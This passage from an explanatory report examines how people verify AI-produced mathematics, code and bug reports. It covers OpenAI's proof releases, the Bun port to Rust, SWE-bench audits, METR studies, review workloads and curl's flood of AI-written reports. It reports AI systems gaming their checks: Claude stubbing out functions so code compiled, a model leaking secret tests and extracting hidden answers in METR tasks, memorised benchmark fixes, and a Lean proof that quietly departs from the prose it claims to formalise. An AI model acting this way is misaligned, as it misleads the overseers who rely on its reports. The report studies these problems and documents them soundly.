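The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said only that the problem had "apparently" been solved, and its rules require a long review. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

After the September dispute, leading mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI helped to set it up. On 29 September the group publicly recommended that AI companies publish results promptly; disclose the model, prompts and computing used; formalise proofs where possible; and not use mathematics as marketing.

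A week later OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public repository, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included the most celebrated result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which a function central to the study of prime numbers has no zeros in a certain region. People edited that paper to make it readable.

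A family can hold several results or several proofs of one result, so dividing 372 by 4,000 to get 9% does not give the success rate. OpenAI also published only what it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

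OpenAI partly followed AGMAI's recommendations. In a statement on 6 October, it said it had consulted the group and would publish corrections under a set protocol, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It released estimates of the computing used, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, AGMAI said its involvement was not an endorsement of the results and that publication was only the first step towards people understanding them.

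About 42% of the collection's main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gives the number as 300 in an article that the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026) republished. The two figures agree if each manuscript counts as one main result, but if each of the 372 families counts as one, 42% would be only about 156. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% at the end of November, possibly from the October documentation.

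OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results might contain mistakes. On 7 October, a day after the release, it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, leaving 719, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the original collection. The true share of faulty manuscripts may be much higher, since few people could have read many of them in a day.

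Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors because the faulty step will not compile. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been a sensible precaution, especially when several manuscripts depend on the same construction, since an error in it can invalidate all of them.

Even so, Lean would have solved only part of the readers' problem. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of Lee's couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and said as a journal editor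 he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he saw, which he thought cited other authors better.

### Yang–Mills: experts vouch for the statement

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's work on two of them and withheld the third. The published work consists of a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems.

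Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem about it requires a rigorous construction of the theory, which mathematicians call proving its existence, and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part.

*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department that has followed the affair critically, quotes OpenAI's announcement. According to the announcement, the model had finished a proof in prose on 9 September, but the Lean version took until 16 October. OpenAI then gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, who were to decide what to do with it. AGMAI called for its immediate release.

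On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean proof, which is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the formalisation matched the problem. They withheld the 1,147-page prose proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand".

In principle, this is a reasonable way to divide the work. Lean checks a million lines that no person could check, and experts judge whether the theorem at the end is the right one. The dispute has been over the second task. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that the theorem falls short of what the prize problem asks for. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs that rely only on "compactness", unless other methods establish further properties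 of the theory. A compactness argument typically takes a series of increasingly accurate approximations and shows that some of them close in on a limit, without revealing much about that limit. According to the post, OpenAI's proof is of this kind, and the company has not established the extra properties.

Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Their opinions carry weight, but a result can be a milestone without meeting the prize's terms. Running Lean again would not help settle the argument, which is about what a statement means, not whether its proof is valid.

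By late November the committee had released the 1,147 pages, referring to the controversy over its decision to withhold them. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the blog's next post on the subject, describes the accompanying assessments as mainly a check that the Lean files match the prose claims. The assessments of the rest of the material, which covers theories beyond pure Yang–Mills, are "highly incomplete". OpenAI had described part of this material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The blog objects that it contains no Higgs field, without which the Standard Model cannot explain why particles have mass. A Lean proof does not show that a press release describes the theorem correctly.

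### A valid proof that is not the one in the paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine how far a Lean check supports the prose proof that comes with it. They begin with a school-level example. For x ≥ −1, the task is to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative for these values of x. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

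They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only the faulty argument and was told that Lean had verified it would conclude that the argument was sound.

The Lean proof can differ from the prose proof because the model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, and no step compares the code with the prose. When the prose contains a real error, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Correct arguments can change too. When Bastounis and colleagues supplied a valid proof about matrices that used eigenvalues, the Lean version proved the same theorem without eigenvalues.

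They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

where F is a given function that repeats periodically in both directions and averages zero, and φ is the unknown. The paper claims that the first m derivatives of φ are under control if the first m + 4 derivatives of F are. In the Lean version, the number is m + 5.

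We can see where these numbers come from by writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂).

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation means dividing wave k by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This can be close to zero, but never by more than a factor of about 1/|k|, so the division costs at most one power of |k|.
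3. Taking m derivatives of φ costs m more powers, which leaves terms no larger than a multiple of 1/|k|³.
4. The number of waves with |k| close to r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof requires one more derivative of F and gets terms of size 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite. Both versions therefore seem to be right, and the difference may not matter for a function with derivatives of every order. But Lean has verified only the weaker version, which assumes the extra derivative. To check the four-derivative claim, a reader still has to work through those steps.

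The second mismatch is larger. The paper uses a bound on the effect of pressure to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version of this bound includes an extra quantity, and its proof uses a different argument.

GPT-6 Astra reported the missing derivative after 3 minutes and 24 seconds, though the question had directed it to the right lemma. Bastounis and colleagues called confirming the mismatches by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". They suspect there are more mismatches and expect to find some in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which they have not yet examined closely.

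They do not claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. That is plausible, and the company says only that its repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. If there are two proofs, Lean has not checked the one that mathematicians are reading.

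### Does the worst case matter in practice?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. A textbook might, for example, define n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, set r = 1/(n + 1), and then remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If n exists, the remark is trivial. But suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n. It always has a solution, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no such n and r is undefined. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark. Lean doesn't enforce this, because the library's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore uses n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the result.

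According to the theorem, no program can determine, for every equation of this general type, whether n exists. This would be true even if the program could use a device that solved the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Based on a stronger version of the theorem, Bastounis and colleagues informally describe faithful translation as harder than any computational problem.

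This probably matters little for research papers. The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but not one that requires a proof that n exists and stops without one. Such a translator would avoid this problem but reject some legitimate texts, which Bastounis and colleagues accept as unavoidable. Similarly, no program can decide every statement about whole numbers, yet mathematicians and models prove new ones all the time.

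A more ordinary explanation for the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files is that the test for success did not require the two proofs to match. A developer could add that requirement, but checking it would take judgement as well as software.

A project at Meta is better evidence of how translation fails in practice. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the files. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user reported that, in the algebraic geometry files, the system had proved only results already in Lean's library. Here the statements themselves were wrong, which is worse than having two different proofs of a true theorem. Meta had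 checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

### Is a verified proof enough if few people understand it?

Some mathematicians are enthusiastic about the results, readable or not. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics.

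The case for accepting such proofs is that a true theorem is useful before anyone understands why it is true. For example, many results in computer science assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If a disproof were verified, researchers would know at once to stop relying on the hypothesis, even if nobody could follow the argument. Understanding may also come later and with less effort, because people can study a result they know is correct without fearing that they are wasting their time. Even the Columbia blog, which calls the Yang–Mills manuscript "slop", concedes that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important may be worth digging through. It also reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of it.

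Opponents reply that theorems were never the main point. In September more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. For a long time, anybody who solved a famous problem had to understand something new to do it, so mathematicians could reward solutions and get understanding as well. That no longer works when a model produces solutions nobody can read, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

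Bastounis and colleagues take a position in between. They agree that it would be useful to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but argue that mathematicians also hope a proof would contain methods they could use elsewhere, and that few will look for those in millions of lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues most fear that everyone will accept an incorrect prose proof because a different proof passed in Lean, and will then learn the wrong lesson from it even though the theorem is true.

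Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the reader needs the proof for. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on Lean, provided that an expert has compared the formal statement with the intended one. Someone who wants to learn from the proof, teach it or extend it needs a readable version that a person has checked.

The unit-distance result had a readable companion paper from the start, and by August OpenAI could list five later papers that built on the result. Bloom and Will Sawin, two of the nine checkers, co-wrote one of them. This suggests that a readable version can lead to further work, but the problem may simply have been a fruitful one, and the later releases are too recent for a fair comparison.

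The companion paper on one proof took nine mathematicians, and there are not enough experts to do the same for 719 manuscripts. At a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, Buzzard said the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results, but it gave no dates when it made the promise.

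## Software: code that passes its tests

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He supervised the work alone, using about 50 automated workflows, and merged the result after 11 days. The merge added more than a million lines, too many for him to read in full, so he relied heavily on automated tests.

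Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not an independent one.

### How the port worked

Zig programmers have to release memory by hand. Bun often crashed or wasted memory because its code released the same memory twice, used it after releasing it, or never released it at all. Rust's compiler rejects most code that makes the first two mistakes, and Rust releases most memory automatically.

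Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. Up to 64 instances ran at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

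The new code had to pass several checks. The compiler at first reported about 16,000 errors. The reviewing instances could compare each new file with the old program, which showed what the file was supposed to do. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He says nobody skipped or deleted any.

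In one early case, Claude exploited the checker. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and then broke. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

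In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that function in every version of the program. The Rust code used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the released version, along with everything inside it. The function added a file to a list that Bun uses to update web pages during development, so these updates worked in the debug version but sometimes failed in the released one.

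Another regression came from a placeholder number that Claude never replaced. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

The old program was also an imperfect checker, because a faithful translation copies its bugs. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Bun's developers had released that Zig version with these bugs despite their large collection of tests, so passing the same tests could not show that the port was bug-free.

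The first numbered release of the port, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues. Bun 1.4 also added many features and inherited old bugs, so this number is not a count of porting mistakes.

### Tests that reject correct code

Bun's tests passed code that had faults, but tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI found many such tests when it audited two benchmarks that AI companies used to compare coding models.

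SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Three experts screened each problem in 2024. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests on the model's code. The first set comes from the same change as the developers' own fix, and its tests fail on the original code but should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set checks that the model's code has not broken anything that worked before.

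OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details missing from the description. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix would fail if it had no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

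OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate of flawed problems does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and some of the 362 it did not audit may also be flawed. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because every problem came from a fix that a project had accepted. However, even a good fix can come with tests that every other good fix would fail.

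A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions.

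OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken problems, and a panel of engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post reporting an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the problems are unsolvable.

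The best score on those 731 problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be false, because the engineers judged that 9.4% of all the problems had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Models may also have copied some solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

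### Passing code that maintainers would refuse

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, want more than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

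The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these, so human review is a noisy check too. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed.

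Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so they were plainly false passes. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those count as wrong depends on what the code is for. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about style, but maintainers have to read and modify a project's code for years.

The study probably somewhat understates how well the models would do in normal use. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

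METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, for 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which checked whether the tests would reject some correct solution. Tests can have that flaw even when the particular patches they rejected were wrong.

### Testing a rule instead of examples

Suppose a restaurant wants a function that divides a bill, in whole cents, as evenly as possible among n people. A model writes this in Python:

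```
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The symbol `//` divides and throws away any remainder. The function then lists the result n times. A programmer writes three tests:

| Input | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cents, 4 people | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Pass |
| 90 cents, 3 people | 30, 30, 30 | Pass |
| 500 cents, 2 people | 250, 250 | Pass |

The function is wrong. If three people share a bill of 100 cents, each pays 33 and the restaurant loses a cent. The function still passes its tests because whoever wrote them chose bills that divide evenly, as people tend to do when they work out the expected answers in their heads.

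In a *property-based test*, the programmer states a rule that every answer must satisfy, and software generates the inputs. Here the rule is that there are n shares, they add up to the total, and no two differ by more than one cent. If the software picks totals from 0 to 999 and values of n from 1 to 10 at random, the function breaks the rule on about 71% of inputs. A test of ten such inputs would miss the bug only about once in 200,000 runs. Many tools then look for the simplest input that fails, such as one cent shared by two people, for which the function returns 0 and 0.

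The programmer doesn't have to work out an expected answer, but the rule has to be complete. If the rule required only that the shares add up to the total, a function that charged the first person for everything would pass.

Random inputs are also poor at finding rare faults. If a function failed for only one total in a million, a thousand random totals would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Fuzzing reduces this problem by favouring inputs that reach new parts of the code, and it usually checks only that the program doesn't crash. Bun's developers now run it continuously on the parts of the program that read files. By July it had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Neither random inputs nor fuzzing would have helped METR's maintainers with code that worked but was badly written.

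### Scores that depend on whether cheating counts

Tests are a weaker check still when a model finds ways around them. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
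|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

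METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, as would anyone who wants working software. This may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

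METR could make this table only because it looked for cheating. A company that accepts any code that passes its tests is in effect using the last row.

### What happens to reviewers

Most companies review code as well as testing it. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. This worked well enough when code took longer to write than to read.

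*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person began using AI tools, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Developers started at different times, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the tools from anything that affected the whole company, including the target.

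The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. He et al. attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%, with a rise of about 12% when a developer started using it and further gains with continued use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

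Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than the total did.

Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company handled the extra work mostly with automated review.

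| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, and that share hardly changed. The record doesn't show whether they read the code carefully or just clicked approve.

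It is harder to say whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this a slight drift, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the company had changed the check it used to decide what to merge. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

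But developers often repair a faulty change without undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests as a whole grew to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They had no data on failures in use or on how easy the code would be to maintain.

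Other research suggests that human review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, including many AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The large drop was among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024 but later reviewed fewer than 30%, or about 40% when the comparison is limited to the same active projects.

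Findings also differ on whether AI-written changes spend longer in review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size and author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than those from people. It suggests that developers may give agents narrower tasks, which would explain the faster merging without implying that agents' code needs less scrutiny.

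### More code, but not much more software

He and colleagues measured changes that developers submitted, but there are more steps between a submitted change and software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through those steps. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

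| Output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are the combined effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to human work, such as reviewing and preparing releases, that AI has not sped up as much. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

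A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let x be the amount of code and h the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output also starts at 1. If x doubles while h stays the same, output rises by 21%. If x becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26% in total. Most of the benefit of extra code therefore comes from the first doubling, and after that only more or faster human work helps much.

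The estimate does not directly measure a shortage of reviewers. Developers might ship more changes in each release, and 17 times as many lines of code do not necessarily do 17 times as much. There may also be a shortage of users. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them.

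### Deciding what people read

A company that can't have people read every code change must choose which ones they read. He and colleagues recommend making that choice in advance, setting targets for the depth of review, and tracking code that nobody has read. The company they studied had begun to let some changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval.

One way to decide how much review a change needs is by the harm a false pass would do. Automated checks might be enough for a correction to a help page, while an ordinary feature needs one human reviewer and a change to how the software stores passwords needs a security specialist. Reviewers' time then goes to the changes where L, the loss from acting on a wrong candidate, is largest. Changes need to be categorized with some care, because even a one-line change to a settings file can shut down a whole service.

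Code-hosting services can also block a change until a designated owner of the affected files approves it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, suggests why this might be needed. Contributors with no ownership of the code submitted 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI. Contributors with little ownership got these approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Requiring an owner's approval adds protection only if the owner reads the change before approving it.

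Small changes are easier to read and undo, but Sumner ported Bun in one large change because he thought that translating it piece by piece would require a lot of temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He was cautious about the release, though. He merged the port on 14 May but at first offered it only as a "canary" version, which users had to choose to install. Anthropic put it into its own coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, and Willison confirmed in July that his copy contained the Rust code. The cloud company Prisma had encountered memory leaks and connection failures with the old version of Bun, and found in tests that the canary version handled them. The numbered release came more than three months after the merge.

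A staged release is a test in which users supply the inputs, and the coverage formula gives the size it needs to be. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The trial users also need to resemble the rest, since no number of small projects would have revealed Bun's limit of 270,272 filenames.

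When a fault appears, the developers can roll back, returning users to the previous version while they repair the new one. This limits the damage from bugs like Bun's, which mostly caused crashes or broke a feature. Rolling back can't recover data that the new version deleted without a backup, or passwords that it sent to a stranger.

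## curl: bug reports sent to volunteer maintainers

The maintainers of an open-source project can't make the strangers who send them bug reports send fewer, whereas a company can tell its developers to submit less code when its reviewers fall behind. The open-source project curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, printers and many other products.

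Anyone may report a suspected security flaw in curl. Each report is a candidate that curl's security team has to check. The team had seven members in 2025 and six in October 2026. Membership is unpaid. Stenberg works on curl full time, but in 2025 none of the other members did.

### False reports and who paid for them

From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty that paid for genuine security flaws reported through the service HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). But about 20% of that year's reports were what he calls AI slop, plausible descriptions by a language model of flaws that did not exist. He suspected that AI had produced some of the other bad reports too. Only about 5% of the year's reports turned out to be genuine, well below the share in earlier years.

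Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, which makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Only 5% of reports were genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours per real flaw. The average would be below 240 hours, because few reports took three hours. But eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some team members might have only three hours a week for curl.

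The cost formula given earlier treats generating a candidate and checking it as if one person did both. Here the reporter generates the report and collects the reward, which averaged about $1,100, while the project does the checking. If a reporter spends a dollar's worth of time and computing on each report, sending one is profitable on average whenever its chance of being right is better than about 1 in 1,100. If everyone reported at those odds, the team would spend at least 1,650 hours checking reports for each genuine flaw.

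Few reporters can have been that calculating. Stenberg thought that many of them sincerely believed they were helping.

### A list of 200 suspected bugs

By May 2025 Stenberg had not seen a valid security report made with AI help. The first came in August, from Google's Big Sleep team. In September Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, began sending more. He scanned curl's code with AI tools, then reviewed the results by hand and with other models before reporting them, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*. Stenberg was impressed and asked him for the unreviewed results.

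The first list contained over 200 suspected problems and led to about 50 fixes, Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). Of the rest, some were false alarms and many were too minor to bother with. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, counted 49 completed changes that credited Rogers's data. More lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle brought the total to over 400 suspected problems. ZeroPath, which sells the main tool Rogers used, reports around 170 fixes.

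None of the first 50 bugs was critical. Most were small slips, such as mixed-up variables, or memory that the program failed to release in unusual situations. In one case a comment in the code described an input as optional when the code required it. curl's developers already ran several conventional analysis tools and fixed everything those tools reported. Stenberg thinks the AI tools found more bugs partly because they can read all the code at once. The older tools analyse one build at a time, and developers can build curl in countless combinations.

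Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of the work on the first list and got through it in a couple of days. If each worked ten hours a day, they spent about 12 minutes per item, compared with at least 90 minutes for a security report. Rogers presented the items as potential issues, so one developer could skip anything trivial, whereas several people have to agree on whether a reported security flaw puts users at risk. Rogers had not reviewed this list, so his filtering can't explain the difference, but his earlier, filtered reports had shown that his tools were worth some attention.

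### What a reproducer saves

A *reproducer* is a script or small program that makes an alleged fault happen. Suppose someone claims that a photo program crashes if a caption is longer than 1,000 characters. To check this by reading the code, a developer has to find where the program stores captions and trace every way a long one could get there. If an earlier step cuts captions to 500 characters, the claim may be false, but the developer has to find that step before rejecting the report. If the report includes a script that adds a long caption, the developer can run it and see within a minute whether the program crashes.

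The developers need a reproducer to test their fix, so somebody has to write one. Stenberg explains in a guide for bug reporters that those who leave it out pass the work on to the project. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023 and included everything needed to reproduce it. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

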